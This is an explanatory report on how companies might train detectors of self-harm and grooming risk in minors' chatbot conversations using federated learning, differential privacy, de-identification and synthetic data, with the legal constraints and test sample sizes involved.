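Training across phones involves thousands or millions of devices, each holding one person's messages, and many drop out when their batteries run low. Training across institutions, such as helplines, hospitals or schools, involves only a few participants, but each has a large collection of messages, reliable computers and staff who can read the text.

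### What can an update reveal?

Suppose a girl's phone trains a very simple detector on one conversation. The software turns the conversation into a list of numbers, x, and the detector multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a score, p. The label, y, is 1 for "at risk" and 0 for "not at risk". One training step changes the detector in proportion to:

- (y − p) × x for the weights
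- (y − p) for the constant

Anyone who sees this update can divide the change in the weights by the change in the constant and recover x exactly. The change in the constant is positive only if the label was "at risk", so the update also reveals her label. Training on several conversations obscures this information but does not reliably remove it.

Updates to a full language model can reveal the words in a conversation. The model has a separate set of parameters for each word or part of a word, and an update can show which of these sets the text used. One attack recovers the list of words this way, then uses another language model to put them in order. Other attackers start with a random guess at the text, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one.

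These attacks are improving. According to *SOMP* (2026), an earlier method could reconstruct whole batches of text exactly, and *SOMP* extends such attacks to updates that combine more samples. *TIGER* (2026) warns that people may underestimate the risk when existing attacks fail. Most attacks assume the attacker runs the server, but *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes theft by another participant.

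Secure aggregation protects against a curious server by letting it see only the sum of the updates. Suppose Anna's, Ben's and Cara's phones want to send 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of phones secretly agrees on a random number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts:

| Phone | True value | Random numbers | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 4 | +50, +20 | 74 |
| Ben's | 7 | −50, +90 | 47 |
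| Cara's | 1 | −20, −90 | −109 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server can compute the total, 12, but not what each phone contributed. Real systems do this for every parameter and can cancel the random numbers of phones that drop out.

*Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages* (2019) notes that practical versions typically assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. A dishonest company could surround Anna's phone with fake phones, then subtract their known updates from the total to obtain Anna's. Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to spot, such as a groomer sending updates that teach the detector to ignore grooming.

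Secure aggregation does not limit what the finished detector reveals about its training data. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, therefore recommends adding a technique such as differential privacy.

### Where does it fit?

Most chatbots run on a company's servers, so the company already has the conversations. Sending the detector to phones would protect very little unless the company also deleted its own copies and stored the chat history only on the phone. Even then, the girl's words would pass through the server whenever the chatbot replied. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) similarly notes that federated learning protects data while a mental-health tool is being trained, but patients usually still send their words to a server when they use the finished model. Federated learning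 makes more sense for a chatbot that runs entirely on the phone.

Federated learning also suits end-to-end encrypted messaging, where only the phones hold readable text. Meta announced such encryption for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. A grooming detector for these chats would have to run on the phone, and federated learning is one of the few ways to train it on real messages. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the phone warns only its user, who decides whether to report the other person. If the phone alerted the company or the police automatically, many people would reasonably feel that their messages were no longer private.

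Groups of helplines are probably the best fit, because their counsellors already label conversations. At Nummer gegen Kummer, a German helpline organisation whose children's phone line has 77 centres, counsellors fill in an electronic report on the issues each caller discussed, according to *Young people's mental and social distress in times of international crisis*. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* describes how counsellors at krisenchat, a German service that young people contact by WhatsApp or SMS, ask screening questions and identify those at risk of suicide. A small helpline may have too few such cases to train a good detector on its own.

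Evidence from hospitals suggests that small institutions would benefit from training together. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 health studies of federated learning and similar methods. These methods were more accurate than training at a single site in 83% of comparisons. Central training beat them in 78% of comparisons of accuracy and a related measure for images, but when both approaches scored at least 80%, the typical gap was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of these studies concerned cancer, COVID-19 or brain disease, so the gap for teenagers' messages could differ.

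Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, found that among 21 Brazilian hospitals, the substantial gains from federated learning were concentrated in those with fewer than 500 patients. A large helpline might therefore gain little and need another reason to join.

The helplines would also have to agree on what "at risk" means. Nummer gegen Kummer uses its own list of topics, and *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* notes that crisis services vary widely in how consistently they follow guidelines on assessing suicide risk. People who contact a helpline have already decided to ask for help, so a detector trained on their messages might miss a teenager who drops a hint while asking a chatbot about homework.

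Schools would need a much larger group. At the 0.15% prevalence in the earlier example, a school with 1,000 pupils would have one or two at-risk pupils in a given week.

### Who labels a conversation that nobody else can read?

On a phone, there is no counsellor to label the text. The app could rely on users' reports, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that victims of grooming often trust their abuser and may not realise they are being manipulated. Asking a guardian or social worker to check would produce more reports but expose the victim's messages. For self-harm, the app would have to ask a distressed teenager whether she meant what she wrote.

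A larger AI model on the phone could label the conversations instead, perhaps overnight while the phone charges, and the small detector would then train on those labels. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* discusses language models that run on the user's device for mental-health support. This suggests that the approach is becoming practical, although the paper does not test the models as labellers.

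The labeller would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose it has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which is better than the detector in the earlier example. Among a million users, it would correctly label 1,425 as at risk but wrongly label about 4,990 others, so only 22% of its "at risk" labels would be right. For 90% of those labels to be right at the same recall, it could mislabel only about one safe user in 6,300.

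Even if the larger model were that good, the small detector would still be useful. The larger model may be too slow or drain too much battery to read every message as it arrives. It can also label a grooming conversation after reading the whole exchange, including the point at which the adult's intentions become obvious. The small detector can then learn from those labels to recognise the opening messages, when a warning would still help.

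Hindsight works less well for self-harm, because a teenager who hints at distress may never say anything clearer. If the larger model misses the hint, the detector trained on its labels will learn to miss it too. The company also can't inspect the labels on people's phones, so it would have to test the labeller on other conversations, such as those that families have donated.

### Most phones hold no at-risk case

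At the example's prevalence, if the server picks 1,000 phones at random for a round of training, an average of one or two will belong to at-risk users. About 22% of these groups will include none. On a phone with only ordinary conversations, the detector can reduce its errors by scoring everything as safe, and hundreds of phones will push the shared detector in that direction at once.

If the server chose only phones on which the current detector had flagged something, taking part would itself reveal that a user might be at risk, and the detector would learn nothing from the people it misses.

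Chehbouni and colleagues instead sent each simulated phone "warm-up" data, ten stretches of grooming conversation and ten harmless ones, so every phone had examples of both. In real use, the company would still have to collect these examples from public or synthetic conversations. It would also be putting grooming conversations on children's phones. Sending them as lists of numbers instead of readable text would reduce the risk that a child opens them.

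Phones that could contribute may also drop out. In simulations in *Fed-XLM-R* (Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), only about 80% of clients on average finished each round under ordinary federated averaging, because some were too slow. A method that better tolerates uneven progress raised the average to about 92%. If the slow phones belong mostly to teenagers from poorer families, the detector will learn less about how those teenagers write.

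### A phone is not always a private place

Storing conversations on a phone protects them from the company but may expose them to the people at home. The 14-year-old whose stepfather hits her may share a tablet with him, or he may know her passcode. If the app keeps her chats for training, he could find what she said about him, and a stored label of "at risk" would be dangerous even without the chats.

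The app could encrypt this material, hide it behind a separate passcode and delete it after one night's training. It should never keep a chat that the user has deleted. But teenagers who fear discovery are the most likely to delete their chats, so the detector would lose many of the same hidden cases it loses when companies rely on consent.

### How much detection do federated detectors lose?

Early results were mixed. In 2021, Basu and colleagues divided tweets about depression and sexual harassment among ten simulated clients. When the clients had different mixes of tweets, as real phones would, BERT's accuracy was 74% for depression and 64% for harassment, compared with 76% and 84% when it was trained centrally. Adding noise reduced harassment accuracy to about 50%. *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts* (2024) used real phones and reached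 66% accuracy with a small model.

Chehbouni and colleagues ran a more realistic test in 2025. They simulated 10,000 phones, and only 86 of about 15,200 conversations in the federated training set were predatory. That share is still about four times the prevalence in the self-harm example. Each phone used BERT to turn text into numbers and trained a simple model like the one described above. During testing, the detector classified 50 messages at a time, moving forward one message after each classification, and raised a warning once it had classified five of the last ten windows as grooming.

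At a threshold where 1% of harmless conversations caused a false alarm, recall was 83% with central training and 78% with federated training. In the earlier example, a five-point loss meant missing 75 more people a week. However, the federated detector tended to give warnings slightly earlier.

The researchers also tried adding noise in three different places, but did not compare the results at the same false-positive rate:

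| Training | Recall | False-positive rate | What the noise protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no noise | 95% | 7% | |
| Federated, no noise | 85% | 3% | |
| Server adds noise to the combined update | 86% | 3% | Everything from one user, but not from the server |
| Phone adds noise while training | 86% | 4% | Single stretches of conversation |
| Phone adds noise to the text's numbers before training | 64% | 2% | Single stretches, even during training on the phone |

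Adding noise to the combined update barely changed the results, even at a total epsilon of 1. This seems surprising, since noise can badly affect rare cases, but the warm-up data may explain it. A detector trained only on that data already had a recall of 98%, but it wrongly flagged 24% of harmless conversations. The conversations on the phones therefore mainly taught it what ordinary chat looks like, and noise hides common patterns much less than rare ones. In the studies described earlier, donated and helpline conversations also reduced false alarms more than missed cases.

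These results may not carry over to real children. The grooming examples came from conversations between predators and adults posing as children. These adults often tried to get the predator to be explicit or arrange a meeting, which real victims don't do, so real grooming may be harder to recognise. Many of the harmless examples came from chats between strangers instead of friends or relatives.

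Federated detectors for mental health have come close to central training, but in easier tests. In *FedMentalCare*, Sarwar (2025) trained BERT to recognise stress in Reddit posts, with no more than three clients and no added noise. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 80%, compared with 82% for central training. Two models small enough for phones had F1 scores of 67% and 68% and accuracy of about 51%. A model that flagged every post would have scored about the same, since about half of the posts showed stress.

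Karthiga and colleagues trained a model to classify short texts as anxiety, depression or normal, using ten simulated clients. They report the model's accuracy at an epsilon of 1 as 92.3% in one place and 88.3% in another.

| Study and task | Measure | Central | Federated | Federated with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, harassment | Accuracy | 84% | 64% | About 50% |
| Basu and colleagues, depression | Accuracy | 76% | 74% | 43% to 65% |
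| Sarwar, stress | F1 | 82% | 80% | Not tested |
| Karthiga and colleagues, anxiety or depression | Accuracy | 93% | 93% | 92% or 88% |

Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025), in *FedMentor*, also combined noise with federated training on mental-health text. They found little loss in the quality of the models' writing, but they didn't measure detection. Their published algorithm also adds noise without first clipping the updates, so its stated epsilons may not hold.

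None of these studies trained a self-harm detector on minors' conversations across real phones. The 78% recall for grooming is the most useful figure so far, because it comes from a test in which cases were rare and the false-positive rate was fixed.

### Training on a phone is still a secondary use

Teenagers write messages to talk to someone, so training a detector on those messages is a secondary use wherever the training takes place. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* explains that local training must itself comply with the GDPR, and that organisations that train a model together may share legal responsibility. A company therefore needs a legal basis, and an exception under Article 9 for health data. The ePrivacy Directive also generally requires consent before a company accesses information stored on someone's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the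 user requested.

Federated learning could still help a company pass the GDPR's compatibility test, because it avoids a central collection of conversations that an employee could read or a hacker could publish. However, the AEPD warns companies in its guide not to assume that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. If someone can reconstruct a girl's words from an update, the company has received her personal data even though it never asked for the text.

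In the United States, a company might argue that it never collected a conversation that stayed on a child's phone, so COPPA and the limits in Adam's Law do not apply. That argument would be stronger if the company used secure aggregation and noise than if its staff could read the updates. It would be weaker in Washington, whose health-data act also covers inferences such as an "at risk" label.

It is also harder to honour a teenager's withdrawal of consent than it would be with a central collection. To retrain the detector without that teenager's conversations, the company would need the other users' conversations to still be on their phones. If those have been deleted, it would have to start again with whatever conversations are on the phones now.

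## Can synthetic or de-identified conversations replace real ones?

Federated learning leaves conversations on teenagers' phones, where engineers can't read or label them. A company could instead give engineers text they can read freely because it doesn't identify a real teenager, either by stripping identifying details from real conversations (de-identification) or by having a model write synthetic ones.

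### Removing names and dates

HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, rarely covers chatbot companies, but it sets out two widely used ways to de-identify text. Under the first, Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, phone numbers, account numbers and dates more exact than the year.

Suppose a girl writes on 10 May: "Ever since Josh moved to Fresno I've just been waiting for my birthday on the 12th. After that nobody has to put up with me." De-identification might replace the name, place and date with placeholders, leaving "my birthday on [date]." A reader could no longer tell that her birthday is two days away, which is what makes the message urgent. Hanson warns that the Safe Harbor standard often removes context like this, which a detector needs. A company can keep some of it by inventing new names and moving every date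 by the same number of days, but the shifted dates would no longer meet the standard.

The second method, Expert Determination, lets an organisation keep more detail if a specialist concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Hanson points out that language models make such a low risk harder to guarantee, because they are good at recognising the "fingerprints" people leave in their text.

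Some of these fingerprints are facts. If a girl mentions three unrelated things about herself, each true of one user in a hundred, only about one user in a million fits all three. On the service in the earlier example, she is probably the only one who does. Other fingerprints are habits of style, such as a favourite misspelling or an odd way of using emoji. Someone with a copy of her public posts could compare them with the conversation, and a close friend might recognise her without any software.

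De-identification therefore does not fully meet any of the three demands. The company still keeps and reuses a version of the conversation, and the remaining text may reveal who wrote it. Removing identifying details before anyone labels a conversation is still worthwhile, because a labeller who sees no names is less likely to recognise a child they know.

### Conversations written from clinical guidance

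To make unseeded synthetic conversations, clinicians describe the kinds of people a detector should recognise, and a model role-plays them without any real conversations to guide it. This meets all three demands with respect to the service's users.

The most thorough recent example comes from the digital health company Sword Health. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, worked with clinical psychologists to sort users' messages into three categories:

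- **Safe:** no sign of imminent risk. This includes symptoms of depression, past trauma and figures of speech such as "drowning in work".
- **Self-harm:** direct or indirect suicidal thoughts, or extreme hopelessness about what lies ahead.
- **Harm to others:** threats against particular people, or abuse or neglect of someone in the user's care.

These categories suit a therapy app for adults better than a service for teenagers. A 14-year-old who reports that her stepfather hits her is neither threatening anyone nor neglecting a dependant, so she doesn't clearly fit any of them. The training labels also count passive suicidal thoughts (thoughts of death with no intent to act) as safe if the person has strong protection, such as supportive relationships. The detector's task is therefore narrower than in the earlier example, where any suicidal thoughts counted.

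To make the training data, Farinhas and colleagues wrote about 300 scenarios with clinicians' help. Each scenario set out a patient's symptoms, mood and way of talking, and whether the risk would rise, stay ambiguous or fade. One language model played the patient while another replied as a therapist without seeing the scenario. The model that played the patient then read each finished conversation and labelled every patient message five times, and the researchers kept the majority label. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, of which 62% were safe, 21% showed self-harm risk and 17% showed risk to others. The researchers used them to fine-tune two existing safety models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

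The test conversations came from people. Ten licensed psychologists played patients in 25-minute chats with an AI therapist, and three others labelled each message without seeing the AI's reply to it. The result was 67 conversations with 1,134 patient messages, only 3.7% of them unsafe. Farinhas and colleagues then compared their detectors with general-purpose filters, which they had given the same categories and a few examples:

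| Detector | False-positive rate at 90% recall | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| MindGuard, 4 billion | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| MindGuard, 8 billion | 3.1% | 5.4% |

At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard model raised about half as many false alarms as the best general filter. This is a good result for a detector trained on fewer than 6,000 invented messages. But it is imprecise, because only about 42 of the 1,134 test messages (3.7%) were unsafe, which gives a measured recall of 90% a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

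The false-positive rates apply to single messages, and conversations in the test had about 17 patient messages on average. If mistakes were independent, a rate of 3.1% per message would mean at least one false alarm in about 41% of entirely safe conversations. The true share is probably lower because mistakes tend to cluster, and ordinary homework chats should cause fewer false alarms than talk about trauma. But a company couldn't assume that MindGuard would falsely flag close to 1% of *users*, as in the earlier example.

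Farinhas and colleagues also had a model act out 145 scripted crises, five times each, in conversations with AI therapists. One therapist model, GLM-4.6, failed to respond to the crisis in 25.1% of conversations by itself and in 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard detector, a 70% reduction. The best general filter reduced failures by 44%. However, GLM-4.6 had also played the patients in the training conversations, labelled their messages and judged the outcomes of this test, so any blind spot it has would affect both the training and the evaluation.

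MindGuard shows that a detector trained on synthetic conversations can outperform a general filter. It doesn't show how synthetic conversations compare with real ones as training data, because nobody trained the same detector on real conversations.

### Synthetic, real and mixed training data

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025), in *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, made that comparison with posts from Reddit. They reviewed 51 psychology articles to find the main risk factors for suicidal thoughts, and used GPT-3.5, by now an old model, to write posts about each. Two people checked the labels and changed about 10% of them. The researchers then trained the same small language model on real posts, on synthetic posts, and on a mixture of synthetic posts and about 30% of the real ones:

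| Training data | F1 on real posts | Accuracy on real posts | F1 on synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 87% | 87% | 70% |
| Synthetic | 81% | 72% | 86% |
| Mixed | 91% | 88% | 90% |

With synthetic posts alone, accuracy on real posts fell by 15 percentage points, a drop that the F1 score only partly reflects. Mixing synthetic posts with less than a third of the real ones worked at least as well as using all the real posts. A company might therefore need fewer real conversations, even if it can't do without them. *SynSym* (2026) reports that in earlier mental health research, synthetic data also improved detectors when researchers combined it with real data, though the synthetic data usually imitated only one platform.

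Synthetic posts can also cover subjects that real collections lack. When Ghanadian and colleagues searched three Reddit collections for 23 risk factors, their software found no posts about the stigma that gay and transgender people face, and none about the death of a loved one. The synthetic set had about 40 of each. This could help with teenagers who hide their distress, since clinicians can describe a boy who has told nobody that he is gay even if no such boy has agreed to share his chats. The detector trained on real posts did much worse on the synthetic ones, perhaps because its training data lacked some of these subjects, or perhaps only because GPT-3.5's style differs from that of real posts.

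Neither study shows how well its detectors work for minors. Psychologists played the patients in MindGuard, and the Reddit users are anonymous, so some may have been teenagers, but nobody can measure recall for them separately. The test of the *YouthSafe* detector came closer to measuring performance for minors, because a little over a quarter of its examples came from chatbot conversations donated by teenagers and young adults.

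### Too tidy and too explicit

The best evidence on how invented teenage conversations differ from those that teenagers write concerns bullying. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, started with ten WhatsApp conversations in which teenagers had acted out bullying scenarios for an earlier study. They compared these with 120 conversations that three models had written from the same scenarios. The models got the outline right: bullies gave more orders and made more accusations than victims, and each role spoke about as often as it should. The details were further off:

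| Share of messages | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies' messages that joke | 13% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Victim's supporters' messages that joke | 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Victim's supporters' messages that apologise or defend | 25% | 71% | 99% | 81% |

In the synthetic versions, the victim's friends spend most of their time defending the victim and almost never joke, whereas real friends wander off the subject and try to be funny. GPT-4o toned down the abuse, while Grok-2 exaggerated it. Kazemi and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a bullying detector trained on synthetic conversations can do nearly as well as one trained on authentic ones, so these distortions may not matter much for spotting obvious bullying. They matter more for self-harm, because the detectors trained on teenagers' Instagram messages had the most trouble telling a joke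 from a disclosure. A detector can't learn to do that from conversations in which the distressed person and her friends are always serious.

Models can write indirect hints if researchers ask for them. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) started with explicit thoughts of death, rewrote them as indirect remarks and set them in a realistic situation, such as a factory closing. It kept about 1,300 texts in which two readers agreed they could see suicidal thoughts. This is a sensible quality check, but it also removes any hint too faint for one of the readers, and a detector is most likely to miss those hints. Losing a factory job is also an adult's crisis, so someone would have to supply the teenage equivalents.

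Slang is a problem for a similar reason. A model can use only expressions from its training data or instructions, so it can't produce slang that teenagers adopt later. A company could pay a panel of teenagers to explain new expressions and correct the model's dialogue. It could also ask them to act out conversations, as the WhatsApp study did, though acting out suicidal distress could harm a teenager who has felt it. Young adults who have recovered might be better suited to those roles, but their slang would be a few years old.

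The model that writes the conversations can also pass on its own mistakes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, warns that synthetic text about abuse can repeat or amplify the generating model's biases. If a model associates self-harm with girls, it will write few conversations involving distressed boys. If it misreads a vague remark about death as philosophy, as the chatbot in Hanson's example did, it may label similar remarks as safe, and the detector will learn to ignore them. Using different models to write and label the conversations would reduce this risk, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

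A detector can learn to recognise a text's writer instead of signs of risk. *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* raises this danger for collections in which synthetic notes greatly outnumber real ones, and its researchers tested their models only on real notes. Testing on synthetic text can make a detector look much better than it is. *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings* reports near-perfect detection of suicidal thoughts, but one model wrote all the self-reports used for training and testing, so the score mostly shows that this model writes consistently.

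### Rewriting real conversations

Seeding is meant to fix these faults. The company shows a model some real conversations and asks for similar ones, or first fine-tunes the model on real conversations. The output can then include teenagers' slang, jokes and evasions. But seeding requires real conversations, so it does not meet the demand to avoid reusing them. Even if the company deletes the originals afterwards, the new text may reveal details from them if it follows them closely.

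Jarvers, Ecker and colleagues (2024), in *M.I.N.I.-KID interviews with adolescents*, used real interviews with adolescents to generate synthetic data. Clinicians in Regensburg, Germany, interviewed 53 people aged 12 to 19 about symptoms of depression. Forty of them had a diagnosis. All 53 consented in writing, as did the guardians of those under 18. The interviews produced about 4,000 pairs of questions and answers. The researchers then showed GPT-3.5 ten real answers at a time and had it answer another interview question in the same style, which produced about 8,000 synthetic pairs.

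A language model trained only on the real interviews correctly classified 98% of held-out real answers as depressive or not. Its accuracy on synthetic answers was 90%, barely above the 87% it would have scored by calling every answer depressive. GPT-3.5's imitations evidently differed from the real answers, even though its prompt included ten examples. Training on real and synthetic answers together raised accuracy on synthetic ones to 97%, but Jarvers and colleagues did not test that model on real answers alone. Their results therefore do not fully support their conclusion that synthetic data lose no validity.

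The 98% may be too high as well. The researchers seem to have divided answers, rather than people, between training and testing, so the model could have learned to recognise particular speakers. GPT-3.5 also refused to answer some of the interview questions about suicide, which Jarvers and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's policy. Answers to those questions are the examples a detector most needs. A company that runs its own models could turn off such refusals for this purpose, but a university that depends on a public chatbot may not be able to.

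### How much leaks through

Synthetic text seeded with real conversations can carry private details into a dataset that people then treat as harmless. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), mostly Google researchers, note in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that good synthetic data can look as sensitive as the originals, because the patterns that make it useful are often the ones that make the originals private.

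Leaks are hard to count because a model can produce a real person's details by chance. If it invents enough phone numbers, some will belong to real people. Amin and colleagues call these coincidences phantoms, and measure them by splitting the real data into two groups at random. They generate the synthetic text from only one group, then search it for details that are rare in the real data and count how many come from each group. Suppose each group has 5,000 teenagers, and the synthetic text matches 40 rare details from the group used to generate it and 15 from the other group. Coincidence accounts for about 15 of the 40, so about 25 are probably real leaks.

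Phantoms were common. In one financial dataset, 271 of 763 apparent leaks of personal details were phantoms, so an auditor who counted every match would have greatly overstated the risk. The method needs only the synthetic text and the two groups of real data, so a custodian could use it without access to the generator.

The audit checks for three kinds of leak: personal details such as names, rare strings of words, and records that have been reworded but keep their meaning. The last is probably the greatest danger for conversations about self-harm, since a paraphrase of what a girl said about her family can identify her even if it repeats none of her phrases. An audit can prove that text leaks, but a clean result means only that the auditor found none of the kinds of leak they checked for.

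Many companies rely on a weaker check, which measures how similar synthetic records are to real ones. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that half of the leading synthetic data vendors use only this kind of check to show that their data are private. One common version looks at the 5th percentile, the distance from real records that only the closest 5% of synthetic records fall below. A collection of 10,000 synthetic conversations could therefore pass even if 400 of them (4%) were near-copies of real ones. The copied conversations would most likely come from people with unusual stories.

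Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that being synthetic does not by itself make data anonymous under the GDPR. A company has to show that nobody can single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them, and it should test this with the strongest known attacks on both the generator and its output. They think differential privacy can meet this standard in suitable settings and that similarity checks probably can't. Their analysis concerns tables, but free text usually gives an attacker more information.

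### Adding a privacy guarantee

A company can make seeded data differentially private in two main ways. It can fine-tune a generator on real conversations using clipping and noise, as it would to train a private detector. Or it can have an ordinary model write many candidate conversations without seeing any real ones. The company then matches each real conversation to the candidates most like it, adds noise to each candidate's match count, and has the model write variations on the candidates with the highest counts.

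Either approach has an advantage over training a detector privately, because once the generator has its privacy guarantee, the company can produce as much text as it likes without weakening that guarantee. Engineers can read and label the text, and train a new detector on it every month, without going back to the children's conversations. But noise still hides rare cases. If only three users in a sample hint at their distress in a particular way, a candidate text that resembles their messages gets about three votes, which the noise may outweigh.

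Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, tried to stay closer to the originals. Their method turns each real post into a synthetic one:

1. Software masks phone numbers and similar details in the real post.
2. A model writes several summaries of it, and the software keeps the five that best match its meaning and mood.
3. The software scores each summary from 0 to 1 for similarity to the post, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the highest.
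4. A language model expands the chosen summary into a full post and then rewrites that.
5. Filters discard results that are too similar to the real posts or that look memorised, and mask any remaining personal details.

The formal guarantee covers only the third step. By then, all five summaries describe the same person's post, so even a random choice among them would produce a summary of what she wrote. The filters in the last step also use the real posts without adding noise. An epsilon of 1 for this method therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than an epsilon of 1 for a whole training run. The proof also assumes that epsilon is at most 1, although the experiments include values of 2 and 4.

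Ma and Rajtmajer tested the method on nearly 9,000 Reddit posts about poverty and hardship. They trained a small model on the synthetic posts and measured how often it predicted the next word correctly:

| Generator | Method | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Private fine-tuning | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-2 | Ma and Rajtmajer | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Voting | 32% | 32% | 32% |
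| GPT-4o-mini | Ma and Rajtmajer | 25% | 21% | 25% |

Their method easily beat private fine-tuning of a small, old model, but voting did better with a newer one. Stronger privacy hardly changed their results, probably because the noise is so large. At an epsilon of 1, its standard deviation is 4.8, while the scores it is added to differ by at most 1. The software is choosing almost at random among five similar summaries, so the choice makes little difference to usefulness or privacy.

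The limited protection comes mostly from the summarising and filtering. Attacks that tried to work out whether a post was among the seeds often did little better than guessing, but their scores ranged from about 37% to 70%, where 50% means guessing. In an example made without privacy noise, the output kept details about a sister, twins, a daughter, autism, homelessness and payments a month overdue. Ma and Rajtmajer present this as evidence that the text is faithful, but someone who knew the family could recognise them from these details. They also acknowledge that an attacker might piece together a person's profile from many synthetic posts that each look safe.

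None of these results measure how well a detector identifies self-harm or abuse. Next-word accuracy mostly reflects common patterns, so a collection of conversations could score well and still contain almost no usable examples of distress expressed indirectly.

A study of schoolchildren suggests that private synthetic data based on small collections can be misleading. In Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, language models wrote programs that generated artificial learning records from noisy statistics about pupils at a lower-secondary school. Four researchers analysed the artificial records, and on average only 36% of their findings held up when checked against the real ones. The records were not conversations, and a large chatbot company would have far more data than one school. A company that trained a detector on private synthetic conversations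 would still have to check it against real ones before relying on it.

### Does synthetic data launder what a company took?

A company could take teenagers' conversations without permission, have a model rewrite them, and delete the originals. It could then say that it trains on no child's data, which would be literally true. But the detector's ability would still come from what those teenagers wrote, and they would have had no more say than if the company had used their words directly. On this view, seeding makes data taken without permission look legitimate.

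The objection seems legally correct, because feeding a minor's conversation to a generator is itself a secondary use. In Europe, the company would need a compatible purpose and an Article 9 exception for that step, even if the output were anonymous. In California, it would have to show that the step was necessary for user safety. American regulators have already ordered companies to destroy algorithms built on children's data, and they could plausibly treat synthetic conversations the same way.

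Rewriting still provides real safeguards, because the company can delete the originals within days and its engineers and contractors need never read them. These safeguards would help the company in the GDPR's compatibility test. Many people would disagree, though, with defenders who argue that nobody is hurt if the text can't be traced back to a teenager. Crisis Text Line had removed names from the conversations it shared with Loris.ai, and the public was still furious because people objected to the use itself.

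It would be better to generate synthetic conversations only from real ones that families have agreed to share, as *YouthSafe* did, so that no chats are reused without consent. The data would still lack conversations from families who didn't agree, and synthetic data can hide that gap. If a company turned 15 donors' chats into 100,000 conversations, its training set would be large but would still reflect only how those 15 people talk.

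The same objection applies to unseeded data, because general-purpose models are trained on internet text that includes posts by distressed teenagers who never agreed to help build a detector. The objection is fair, but it is a weak argument for using minors' chatbot conversations. A detector trained on those conversations would normally start from a pretrained language model too, so it would rely on both the teenagers' posts and the minors' conversations.

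The complaint does give a company reason to check, before calling its data unseeded, whether the generator is a chatbot it has already trained on users' conversations. If so, real teenagers' words may have shaped the output. MindGuard's simulated therapists, for example, were proprietary models that developers had fine-tuned for mental-health conversations, so how free its dialogues are of real patients' words depends partly on those models' training data.

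## How can anyone tell whether a detector works for minors?

No matter how a company trains its detector, it still has to find out how many at-risk minors the detector misses. Testing this takes far fewer conversations than training does, but real conversations are harder to replace in testing.

### How many cases does a test need?

The margin of error on a recall figure depends on how many at-risk people the test includes. Medical researchers calculate the number with Buderer's formula, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out:

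n = z² × R × (1 − R) ÷ (L² × P)

Here R is the expected recall, L is the margin of error, P is prevalence and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. Leaving out P gives the number of at-risk people. For a recall of 85% and a margin of 3 points, that is 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.03², or about 545. Dividing by a prevalence of 0.15% gives the number of randomly chosen users a company would have to check to find them:

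| Margin of error | At-risk people needed | Random users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 33,000 |
| 5 points | 196 | 131,000 |
| 3 points | 545 | 363,000 |
| 1 point | 4,900 | 3.3 million |

Finding 545 at-risk users to test the detector takes more work than finding the 10,000 at-risk examples in the earlier training estimate. Training examples can come from conversations the detector flagged, but a test of recall also needs people the detector missed, so the 545 would come from a random sample of users. At five minutes per user, readers would need about 30,000 hours to review a sample of 363,000 users, compared with 7,000 hours to pick 10,000 at-risk users out of the detector's flags. A company that already had 545 known cases could run the test in minutes.

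Each group of minors needs its own count. If only 60 of the 545 are boys under 15, the margin of error for those boys is about nine points.

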